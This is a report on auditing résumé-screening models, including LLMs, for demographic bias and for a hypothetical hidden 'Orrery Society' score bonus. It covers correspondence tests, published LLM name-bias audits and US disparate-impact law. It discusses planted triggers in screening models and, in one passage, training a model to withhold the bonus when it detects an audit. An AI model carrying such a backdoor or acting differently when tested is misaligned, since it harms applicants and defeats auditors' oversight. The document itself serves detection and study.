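The researchers also tested the effect of listing a club, which makes their study more relevant to the Orrery Society than most other studies. From the second round onwards, 10% of résumés listed an LGBTQ club at high school. Another 10% listed a political or academic club, so that the researchers could separate the effect of sexual orientation from the effect of belonging to any club. None of these clubs had a significant effect on average. But because so few résumés listed an LGBTQ club, the standard error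 for its effect was about three times the standard error for the effect of race.

Kline and colleagues found that listing an LGBTQ club lowered the contact rate by 1.6 points for white applicants but made no significant difference for Black applicants. This is a mild, real-world version of a cue that affects only one group. Analyzing the club's effect without separating applicants by race would have missed this pattern. The study would still have missed a bonus for one particular club, because its analysis grouped many clubs into three categories.

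Contact gaps varied little between the vendors that run employers' hiring websites, and Kline and colleagues take this as a sign that screening algorithms don't explain the differences between employers. That inference is reasonable for preferences based on race or sex, but the similar gaps are very weak evidence against triggered favoritism, since a bonus that hardly any test résumé could activate would not affect any vendor's averages.

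### Identifying individual employers

A regulator deciding whom to investigate needs to know which employers discriminate, but each employer receives only a few test applications. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, worked out how much the results from all the other employers can help to judge each one. Their unit of analysis is the individual job vacancy.

They start by treating each callback as a weighted coin toss. A job calls back each white applicant with probability p_w and each Black applicant with probability p_b, and it discriminates if the two differ. If the tester sends L white applications, the chance that exactly c of them get a callback is given by the binomial formula:

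[L! / (c! (L − c)!)] × p_w^c × (1 − p_w)^(L − c)

The same formula applies to the Black applications with p_b. If a job's callback rate is 20% regardless of race, all five Black applicants will get no callback about 33% of the time, so their getting none is weak evidence of discrimination. The formula assumes that one application doesn't affect the response to another. Kline and Walters checked this using data from a Mexico City experiment that sent eight applications to each job, and found no clear sign of such an effect.

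The next step is to estimate how p_w and p_b vary across all the jobs in an experiment. This gives the prior, the probability that a job discriminates before anyone looks at its own callbacks. Four applications per job are too few to estimate the full distribution, but they are enough to estimate its averages, its spread and how closely the two rates move together. Those estimates set a minimum for the share of jobs that discriminate. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, at least 13% of jobs must have discriminated against Black applicants. In a 2015 study that sent applications from recent graduates to 2,305 jobs, the minimum was 17%.

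Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the job's own callbacks to give a posterior, the updated probability that this particular job discriminates:

P(discriminates given callbacks) = P(callbacks given discriminates) × P(discriminates) / P(callbacks)

Suppose employers call back two of four applicants for each of 1,000 jobs and discriminate by race in 440 of them. That share is close to the minimum Kline and Walters estimated for jobs with two callbacks in the Boston and Chicago data. If an employer ignores race, the chance that both callbacks go to the two white applicants is one in six, so about 93 of the 560 fair jobs will show this pattern by accident. If 333 jobs show it in total, the other 240, or 72% of the 333, must involve discrimination. Kline and Walters calculated the same 72% as a minimum from the real data. A conventional test of one job would use only the one-in-six chance,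 which is far too weak as evidence to accuse an employer.

Accusing employers at a 72% probability would still produce many false accusations. Kline and Walters considered a regulator who investigates only when the posterior probability of discrimination reaches 80%. They fitted a simpler model to the 2015 data, in which employers discriminate heavily in 17% of jobs and not at all in the rest. With two white and two Black applications per job, the regulator would catch almost none of the discrimination. With five of each, the regulator would catch about 7.5% of the jobs with discrimination and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the others. Detection rises to almost 10% if the Black applicants have the stronger résumés, because an employer's preference for the white applicants is then more suspicious.

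If these rates held across 10,000 jobs, employers would discriminate in filling 1,700 of them. The regulator would find about 130 of those, miss nearly 1,600, and wrongly flag at most 17 other jobs. The method is good for choosing whom to investigate, but employers may well be discriminating in jobs it doesn't flag. The rates also depend on the fitted model. Kline and Walters tested a more cautious rule that assumed less about the distribution, and it led to only slightly fewer investigations.

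Sending more applications to each employer makes it much easier to identify which ones discriminate. With a target of 1,000 applications per company, Kline and colleagues identified 23 of their 108 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce only about one mistake among the 23. *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments* (Avivi, Kline and colleagues, 2021) considers a design that adjusts the number and quality of applications to each employer's earlier responses. In calculations based on the 2015 data, this design needed roughly half as many applications to find the same number of discriminating employers.

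### Rare employers and rare triggers

These methods don't apply directly to triggered favoritism, although both problems involve looking for something rare. The methods are used to find the few employers that discriminate, whereas a test for triggered favoritism has to find a trigger, such as the Orrery Society, that appears in few of the applications to a single model.

Once a tester reaches a discriminating employer, every pair of applications adds some evidence, because the employer's bias affects the callback rate of every applicant with those names. The Orrery Society model, by contrast, gives no bonus to 9,995 applications in 10,000. If the first ten test résumés don't mention the society, another ten that don't mention it add no evidence. A later section covers how many test applications a rare trigger requires.

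The two cases can produce the same overall average. Suppose 2,000 employers each use their own model, and one of those models gives men 25 extra points. The average advantage for men is 0.0125 points. One shared model that gives 25 extra points to one application in 2,000 raises the average score by the same amount. If the models are separate, sorting the results by employer would reveal one company with a 25-point gap. To find the shared model's preference, the auditor would have to sort the applications by whether they mention the society, and nobody would think to do that without already suspecting that the mention affects the score.

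There is also no good way to estimate the prior probability that a given screening model has a planted trigger. Kline and Walters could estimate how common discrimination is because they had data on thousands of jobs, some with clear evidence of discrimination. Nobody has a comparable collection of screening models with known planted triggers.

An auditor could still borrow the method by treating each possible cue the way Kline and Walters treat each job. The auditor would add 10,000 different clubs, hobbies and phrases, one at a time, to matched résumés and use all the results to estimate how much an ordinary cue changes the score. If most cues move it by a point or two, one that moves it by 25 would stand out. Hundreds of applications would overwhelm an employer, but a model can score as many copies as the auditor can submit.

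The auditor would need to guard against false alarms. Kline and Walters show that when discriminators are very rare, a conventional test produces mostly false accusations. If one of the 10,000 cues is a real trigger and the auditor tests each at the usual 1% significance level, the test will flag it along with about 100 cues that have no effect. Repeating the test on the flagged cues with new résumés would clear nearly all of those 100, and a 25-point effect would show up again. But if the Orrery Society isn't among the 10,000 cues, repeating the test won't find it.

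## What correspondence tests have found in language models

Most matched tests of language models have changed applicants' names rather than their club memberships. Their results disagree, sometimes about the same model, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

### Teaching applicants in Texas

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used a public-records request to get applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They gave GPT-3.5 the job description and each applicant's résumé and interview transcript, and asked it to write a summary and rate the applicant from 1 to 5.

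The researchers first calculated impact ratios for the real applicants. If only a 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants did better, and with a pass mark of 3 there was almost no difference.

The pool of about 360 Black, 310 white and 80 Hispanic applicants was too small to support firm conclusions from these ratios. If a fair model gave 23% of applicants in every group a score of 5, about the share GPT-3.5 gave overall, the Black pass rate divided by the white one would fall between about 0.76 and 1.32 in 95% of pools this size. For Hispanic applicants, the range would be 0.64 to 1.57. Chance could therefore make a fair model fail the four-fifths rule or an unfair one pass it. Even an exact ratio would not show whether the model was biased or one group was better qualified.

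To separate those explanations, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the applications. The models generally scored women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above white ones. A later version of the study covered eleven models, and its supplement reports that the score gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest pass marks.

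The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance. It also held when they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

Removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed the impact ratios. A simple statistical model could still predict race and sex from the redacted files, because past jobs or dialect can reveal either. If a vendor deletes names before scoring, a test that changes only names will correctly find no effect, but the model may still treat the groups differently because of the remaining text.

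### Later audits of names

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It used four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level vacancies, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in each pair differed only in name. The model had to answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, an advantage of 2.1 percentage points for white names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. In a separate comparison of men and women, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of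 the twelve other models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting data. They took 12 applications from each field and put each under 40 names. Five recent models rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

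Four demographic contrasts, each tested in three fields and three answer formats, gave 36 comparisons. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

A small preference could still exist. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, and the data were consistent with a difference anywhere from 0.002 to 0.092. After collecting more hiring rankings, the researchers could rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 of a rank position. In lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study. When they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check their method, it clearly detected gaps of 0.25 and 0.5 but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.1 from zero.

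The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by one percentage point. Vohra and Ravikiran asked it for only 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions on applications with Black names, so a one-point gap would amount to about one application.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, adapted the test for Japan. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Across five models, résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Instructing the models to ignore the candidate's name and sex made no meaningful difference. Deleting the names removed nearly all of the gap, as expected when only the names differ, but GPT-4o then refused to evaluate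 42% of the applications.

### Clubs, hobbies and wording

Some audits leave names out and vary the parts of a résumé where a club like the Orrery Society would appear. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, began with 100 résumés written for real job advertisements in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version might list chess and a robotics club, another a Malay drum ensemble. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, which gave 4,000 altered résumés.

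The 18 models identified the intended ethnicity and sex very accurately, and they generally favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the American name studies. Asking a model to explain its decision sometimes made the gaps larger. Because each version changed several details at once, the results can't show whether any particular club mattered.

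Tan and colleagues found that ethnicity became hard to identify once they removed the languages, but they always removed languages last. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) therefore gave all 620 of their Australian résumés the same language, English, and varied only community work, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They were always right with explicit clues, but their accuracy with faint ones ranged from 9% to 69%.

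However, the models hardly used what they inferred about candidates' backgrounds when scoring them. Chen and Xiao put any common score difference between minority and Anglo candidates below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. A model's ability to infer someone's background is therefore poor evidence that it discriminates.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed more cues at once than the other studies did. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, titles such as "Mr.", pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations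 of model and role, estimates for the male versions averaged 1% to 2.8% higher.

In a smaller test on 300 résumés with four of the models, the researchers changed the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded words raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in four of the eight, where they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed only the name would have missed much of the difference, and one who changed everything together might have wrongly attributed all of it to the applicant's sex.

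### Realistic hiring contexts

The instructions around a résumé can also create a gap between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models matched résumés and an instruction not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero. Gaps appeared when they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

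Adding details from Meta's careers page raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed those gaps, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Across all the conditions, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. They persisted after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

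The models' written reasoning did not help reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and found that the reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

The researchers also removed the names and added one line describing the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Several models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, so one line about an affiliation can change a decision. The researchers had evidence that race was involved, although the line could also signal prestige or location. Using white-box access and a separate set of texts, they found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from white candidates, then set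 it to a neutral midpoint. This greatly reduced the effect of the college line, and the same method kept the other gaps below 2.5 points.

It isn't clear why the context matters so much. Part of the reason may be that an instruction to accept the top 10% moves the cut-off, so a constant preference could produce a large gap under one instruction and none under another. Most of these tests also had no detailed job description, which made them less like real hiring.

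Later work supports the direction of these results more than their size. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumé collection, with job descriptions added. They found gaps of roughly 3 to 5 points, mostly in favour of women and Black candidates, but the models rarely cited gender or race as a reason. One model also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points. By contrast, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used résumés from the collection in a hiring task and found no significant differences between demographic groups.

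### Why the results disagree

Three of these studies tested GPT-3.5. The model gave slightly higher ratings to women and minority applicants in the Texas study, offered more interviews to men and white applicants in the study by Gao and colleagues, and estimated higher salaries for men in the study by Keita and colleagues.

The model's version may explain some of this. Gaebler and colleagues' later work used a release from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the Texas study, suggests that developers may have overcorrected when they tried to train bias out of their models. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the difference between old and new models. But their claim that the bias reversed between generations depends on a single model from 2023, and the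 Texas study found the newer pattern in a model from the same family. The tasks also differed. The Texas study used long, real applications and required a written summary, while Gao and colleagues used short profiles and allowed only a one-word reply.

The answers a model is allowed to give can by themselves create a gap in selection rates. Chen and Xiao had models compare a résumé containing cultural details with the same résumé without them. When the models had to pick one, they mostly picked whichever came first, and the selection rates produced an impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

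Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar effect of order. When the four candidates had different qualifications, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a rank position. That is roughly twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, though the estimates are too uncertain to show which is really larger. They found no reversal between rating and ranking, but they allowed ties. The reversal in the charity study may have come partly from forcing models to break ties.

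The researchers also nearly misread a side test with reworded instructions. Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but a scheduling error had put them on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

Different cues for the same group can also lead to different conclusions about bias, sometimes in opposite directions, as they did in an analysis of 14.8 million prompts that Young and Matthews (2026) describe in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* Their subject is medicine, but two of their recommendations apply equally to hiring. Testers should use several names per group, in case one name has an effect of its own, and measure the random variation in the model's answers. In one earlier study they cite, a clinical model gave different answers in 8.7% of repeated pairs.

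Audit tools that detect the same kind of bias may still rank different models as the worst. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten such tools on ten models. On age, one forced-choice tool showed a preference for younger candidates and another showed the opposite. An employer that picks the "least biased" model from one published ranking might have picked a different model if it had used another ranking.

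### What a null result covers

When a test finds no difference, the result applies to the cues, instructions, answer format and model version in that test, and only to effects large enough for the test to detect. The studies differ widely in what they changed:

| Study | What changed between versions | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Names, titles and pronouns | Rating from 1 to 5 |
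| Gao and colleagues | Names | Yes or no |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names; in a side test, a hobby or neighbourhood | Rating, yes or no, ranking of four |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Japanese first names | Scores from 1 to 10 |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | Choice between two, score out of 100 |
| Chen and Xiao | Community work, activities and interests | Choice between two, yes or no, score out of 100 |
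| Keita and colleagues | Names, titles, pronouns, affiliations, languages and descriptive words | Salary, list of jobs, short explanation |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names or a college affiliation; also the employer's details and instructions | Yes or no, with or without reasoning |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Signs of sex and race, language skills and other details | Yes or no, with reasoning |

The 36 null comparisons are therefore evidence about 40 names on 36 applications in five models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning turned off. They didn't test other cues, such as an astronomy club like the Orrery Society. The studies of hobbies and activities would be no better at finding a bonus for that club, because the researchers chose details that suggest an ethnicity or a sex, and the bonus needn't be related to either.

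In a side test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the models ranked the copies equal every time. This shows only that the tested details didn't change the ranking in that format.

When asked what the request was for, the models labeled 89% of the comparisons with identical qualifications as checks for fairness or bias, but only 2% of those that the researchers had disguised by varying the candidates' qualifications. Someone planting a preference could try to train the model to withhold the bonus whenever an application looks like part of an audit. An auditor who already suspects a particular club should therefore test it in ordinary-looking applications, submitted separately, as well as in matched pairs.

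## Disparate impact: the legal rule, the statistics and a rare preference

A disparate-impact analysis compares pass rates between groups, so the analyst doesn't need to know which cue to test, as they would in a correspondence test. If a model favours members of the Orrery Society and most of them are men, the bonus will slightly raise men's pass rate. But that rate also includes thousands of men who never joined, which dilutes the effect. A visible gap is unlawful only under certain conditions, and since 2025 the US federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule that covers unintended gaps.

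### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court read the law as covering more than deliberate discrimination, although the words "because of" suggest that motive is what matters. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, recounts the case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Its opinion is hostile to disparate-impact liability, but most of the case history in it is uncontroversial.

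Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

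In 1989, the Court made such cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. The Court held that this imbalance alone did not prove disparate impact, and that the workers had to identify the hiring practice that caused it. It also held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, which the workers then had to disprove. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the ruling on business reasons but kept the requirement to identify the practice.

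Under the 1991 Act, a case that reaches trial has up to three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs without causing the same unjustified harm (National Women's Law Center, 2026).

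The 1991 Act relaxes the first step by letting a plaintiff challenge a selection process as a whole when its parts can't be separated for analysis. That could help someone suing over a large language model, because its weights are unlabelled. It would help less if the preference were a line on a settings page, which a court could easily separate from the rest of the system. But the plaintiff would have to know about the line to challenge it.

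A plaintiff who knew about the Orrery Society bonus would find the later steps fairly easy. The employer would have to explain why belonging to an astronomy club is worth 25 points for an accounting job, for example, and the obvious alternative would be to delete the bonus.

A plaintiff who didn't know about the hidden preference would have to challenge the whole model, and the employer could probably defend it with a validation study, which compares scores with later job performance. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.30 with performance. If 50 applicants in 10,000 receive 25 extra points unrelated to their ability, the correlation falls only to about 0.298. The model would still look job-related because it is job-related for nearly all applicants.

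### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, which uses the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (s_B / n_B) / (s_A / n_A)

Here n is the number of applicants in a group, s is the number selected, and group A has the highest selection rate. Under the text that the EEOC (2024) publishes, federal agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The 0.8 threshold is therefore a rule of thumb for enforcement, and a court can reach a different conclusion.

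Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A gap that fails the rule may not count if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant. For example, if five of ten men and three of ten women are hired, the ratio is 0.6, but one different decision in each group would have made the rates equal.

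The usual test of statistical significance compares the two selection rates, p_A and p_B, with the gap that chance would ordinarily produce:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

In this formula, p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups have the same chance of selection, the denominator is the standard deviation of the gap, and z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

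American courts often ask for a gap of "two or three standard deviations". The phrase comes from a footnote in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years, the county summoned 870 people for grand jury service. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual number was 339, which is 29 standard deviations lower. The Court remarked that with samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random if the gap exceeded two or three standard deviations.

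The Court applied the guideline to hiring later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. A school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. In the whole area, including the city, 15.4% of teachers were Black. At that rate, the expected number of Black hires was 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. If the city was excluded, the share of Black teachers fell to 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on whether the comparison should include the city.

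Both cases concerned intentional discrimination rather than disparate impact, and the judges used the statistics as evidence of intent. Courts later borrowed the guideline for disparate-impact cases, mainly to rule out chance. It is also rather loose, since chance alone produces a gap of at least two standard deviations about once in 22 tests and a gap of at least three about once in 370.

### Fifty people among ten thousand

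Suppose that 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and 20% of each group would pass without any hidden preference. The Orrery Society is now larger, with 50 members among the applicants. All 50 are men, and the bonus gets them all through.

Of the other 4,950 men, 20% pass, which is 990. Adding the 50 members gives 1,040, or 20.8% of all the men. The rate for women is still 20%. The impact ratio is 0.20/0.208, or 0.96, and z is:

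(0.208 − 0.200) / √[0.204 × 0.796 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)] ≈ 0.99

A gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so neither the four-fifths rule nor the significance test gives a reason to investigate. The table shows how many members would change that, still assuming that all the members are men and all pass.

| Members among the 5,000 men | Men's pass rate | Impact ratio | z |
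|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.08% | 0.996 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 20.8% | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 21.6% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| 313 | 25.0% | just under 0.80 | 6.0 |

The gap becomes statistically significant at about 100 members, or 2% of the men. Breaching the four-fifths rule takes more than three times as many members. These figures are based on expected pass rates. Real pass rates vary by chance, so with 100 members the test would detect the gap in only about half of such applicant pools.

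The example also puts all 50 members in one group, which makes the preference easiest to detect. If 30 were men and 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.992 and z would be 0.2. With 25 of each, there would be no gap.

A hidden preference is easier to detect at an employer that rejects nearly everyone, provided the beneficiaries mostly belong to one group. If only 2% of applicants would normally pass, 50 guaranteed places raise the men's rate to 2.98%. The ratio falls to 0.67 and z rises to 3.1, so the preference fails both tests. Just 26 members would be enough to breach the four-fifths rule.

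So far, the extra men have passed without displacing anyone. Now suppose there are exactly 2,000 places. The 50 members take 50 of them, and 19.6% of the other applicants get the remaining 1,950. About 1,020 men and 980 women get through. The ratio is still 0.96 and z is still about 1, but roughly 20 women and 20 non-member men have lost places. Because the women's rate now falls as the men's rises, it takes 271 members rather than 313 to breach the four-fifths rule. The number needed for statistical significance barely changes, from 100 to 98.

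Collecting more data raises z but doesn't change the ratio. The guidelines allow agencies to consider a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable. Four years of the original example, with 50 members a year, would give a z of almost 2 and a ratio of 0.96. With five members a year, the analyst would need nearly 400 years to reach the same z. A large vendor could pool results from many employers and reach a significant z much sooner, but only if it has data on applicants' sex and the same preference is active at every employer.

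An analyst who knew the trigger could compare club members with non-members. In the original example, all 50 members pass and 20% of non-members do, which gives a z of about 14. That would be overwhelming evidence that the model treats members differently, but it wouldn't establish disparate impact, because club membership is not a protected trait.

A plaintiff might instead challenge the bonus as a practice of its own. It goes to 1% of the men and none of the women, a gap with a z of about 7. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) gives some support for looking at a single component. There, Black candidates for promotion had passed a written test at about 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted enough of those who passed that Black candidates did better overall. The Supreme Court held that the people who had failed the test could still sue. The federal guidelines are more lenient, since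 agencies will usually not examine the components if the whole process has no adverse impact. It isn't clear that *Teal* would extend to the Orrery bonus, because the written test kept people out of the next stage, while a woman without the bonus can still pass on her own score. A court might well decide the case on the pass rates, which differ by less than one percentage point.

### Favoritism unrelated to race or sex

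Title VII lets private employers in the United States choose people for bad reasons, as long as the reason isn't a protected trait and doesn't unjustifiably exclude a protected group. Most people would consider the Orrery Society bonus unfair, but if the society's members are as mixed in their protected traits as the other applicants, a rejected applicant probably has no Title VII claim.

The 1986 federal appeals case *DeCintio v. Westchester County Medical Center* comes close to triggered favoritism. Male respiratory therapists said that a manager had added an unnecessary professional registration to a job's requirements so that he could give the job to a woman he was having a relationship with. The court held that this was not sex discrimination, because the manager preferred one particular woman and other women would have lost out to her in the same way.

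A trigger that identifies one person or a few friends works like that registration requirement. Laws that don't depend on comparing selection rates between protected groups may still apply. Federal law bars public officials from hiring their relatives, many public employers have to select on merit, and a vendor that secretly sells advantages to applicants could face fraud or breach-of-contract claims from its customers.

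### Relatives, friends and word of mouth

If a cue is more common in one protected group than another, a preference for it can have a disparate impact even if nobody intended one. The closest precedents involve employers that favoured relatives or relied on employees to tell others about vacancies.

In 1969, a federal appeals court ruled against a union of insulation workers in New Orleans that admitted only close relatives of its members (*Local 53 v. Vogler*). Family ties aren't a protected trait, but all the members were white, so the rule kept out every Black applicant. *Bonilla v. Oakland Scavenger Co.* (1982) concerned a California rubbish-collection company that reserved its shares for relatives and close friends of Italian ancestry, and gave shareholders the better jobs. The appeals court rejected the wish to help one's family as a justification. In *Thomas v. Washington County School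 Board* (1990), another appeals court held that a Virginia school board with a mostly white staff had violated Title VII by favouring employees' relatives and relying on word of mouth.

Employers have won some of these cases. In *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works* (1991), most of a company's entry-level applicants had heard about the jobs from employees. The company had not asked its employees to recruit anyone, and the court held that waiting for people to apply wasn't an employment practice that could cause a disparate impact. Two years later, in *EEOC v. Consolidated Service Systems*, the same court considered a small Chicago cleaning company owned by a Korean immigrant. Koreans made up 81% of its hires but at most 3% of the area's cleaners. The court found no intentional discrimination, because word of mouth was the cheapest way for a small firm to find workers.

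The lamp company's defence would be hard to use for a screening model, because an employer that buys software and rejects people based on its scores does more than wait for applications. The cleaning company's cost argument wouldn't help much either, since a secret score bonus for members of one club doesn't save money.

The cases that workers won, however, involved preferences strong enough to shape a whole workforce. The New Orleans union excluded everyone without a relative in the union. The Orrery bonus barely changes other applicants' chances, so the first step of a disparate-impact claim would be hard to prove. An employee-referral bonus in a screening model might be easier to challenge, because referrals can make up a large share of applications and tend to resemble the existing staff.

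### Choosing a cue because of who has it

Suppose someone picked a club for the bonus because nearly all its members are men. The scores and pass rates could be the same as in the accidental case, but this would be disparate treatment, and the size of the statistical gap would matter much less.

The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a state law that put qualified veterans ahead of everyone else for civil-service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the effect on women was severe. The law survived because the legislature had adopted it to help veterans and accepted the harm to women. It would have been unconstitutional if the legislature had chosen it at least partly because it would harm women. Knowing about a correlation therefore doesn't prove intent by itself, although it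 may be evidence of it.

Title VII applies a similar idea to employers. Since 1991, a plaintiff has only had to show that a protected trait was a motivating factor in the decision, even if other factors played a part. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, so a vendor could not justify the bonus by showing that club members make good accountants. Plaintiffs who prove intent can win compensatory and punitive damages, which aren't available for disparate impact alone.

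A plaintiff can prove disparate treatment without an impact ratio. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company refused to hire women with preschool children for a job but hired men with preschool children. Between 75% and 80% of the people it hired for that job were women, so a comparison of the sexes would not have shown a disadvantage to women. The Supreme Court held that Title VII didn't permit one hiring policy for women with preschool children and another for men with preschool children. It left open whether the company could show that the distinction was a genuine requirement of the job.

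That ruling is directly relevant to a trigger that works for only one sex. If a club's name adds 25 points for men and nothing for women, the model has a different policy for each sex, even if the policy rarely applies. The 1991 Act also bans employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex. It isn't settled whether a model's rating of a résumé counts as a test, but a sex-specific bonus would probably violate the general ban on sex discrimination anyway.

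The law protects applicants of any sex or race, so it makes no legal difference which sex or race the hidden preference helps. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a rule, used by some lower courts, that required extra evidence from majority-group plaintiffs.

A plaintiff needs evidence of why someone chose the cue. The best evidence would be a message in which an engineer suggests the club because its members are men. Without that, the plaintiff might show that the person who chose the club rejected similar clubs with more women, or had no other believable reason for the choice. Matched applications could prove that the bonus exists, but not why it exists. If the model came to prefer a mostly male club by accident, the plaintiff would normally have to bring a disparate-impact claim, because nobody chose the cue.

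Intent is more complicated when several companies are involved. If a vendor's engineer planted the trigger without the employer's knowledge, the employer could argue that it had no discriminatory motive. The Supreme Court held in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), under a law protecting military reservists, that an employer can be liable for a biased supervisor's influence on a decision that someone else makes. A vendor's engineer isn't the employer's supervisor, so courts would have to extend that reasoning. A later section discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an applicant is suing the vendor.

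### The federal retreat since 2025

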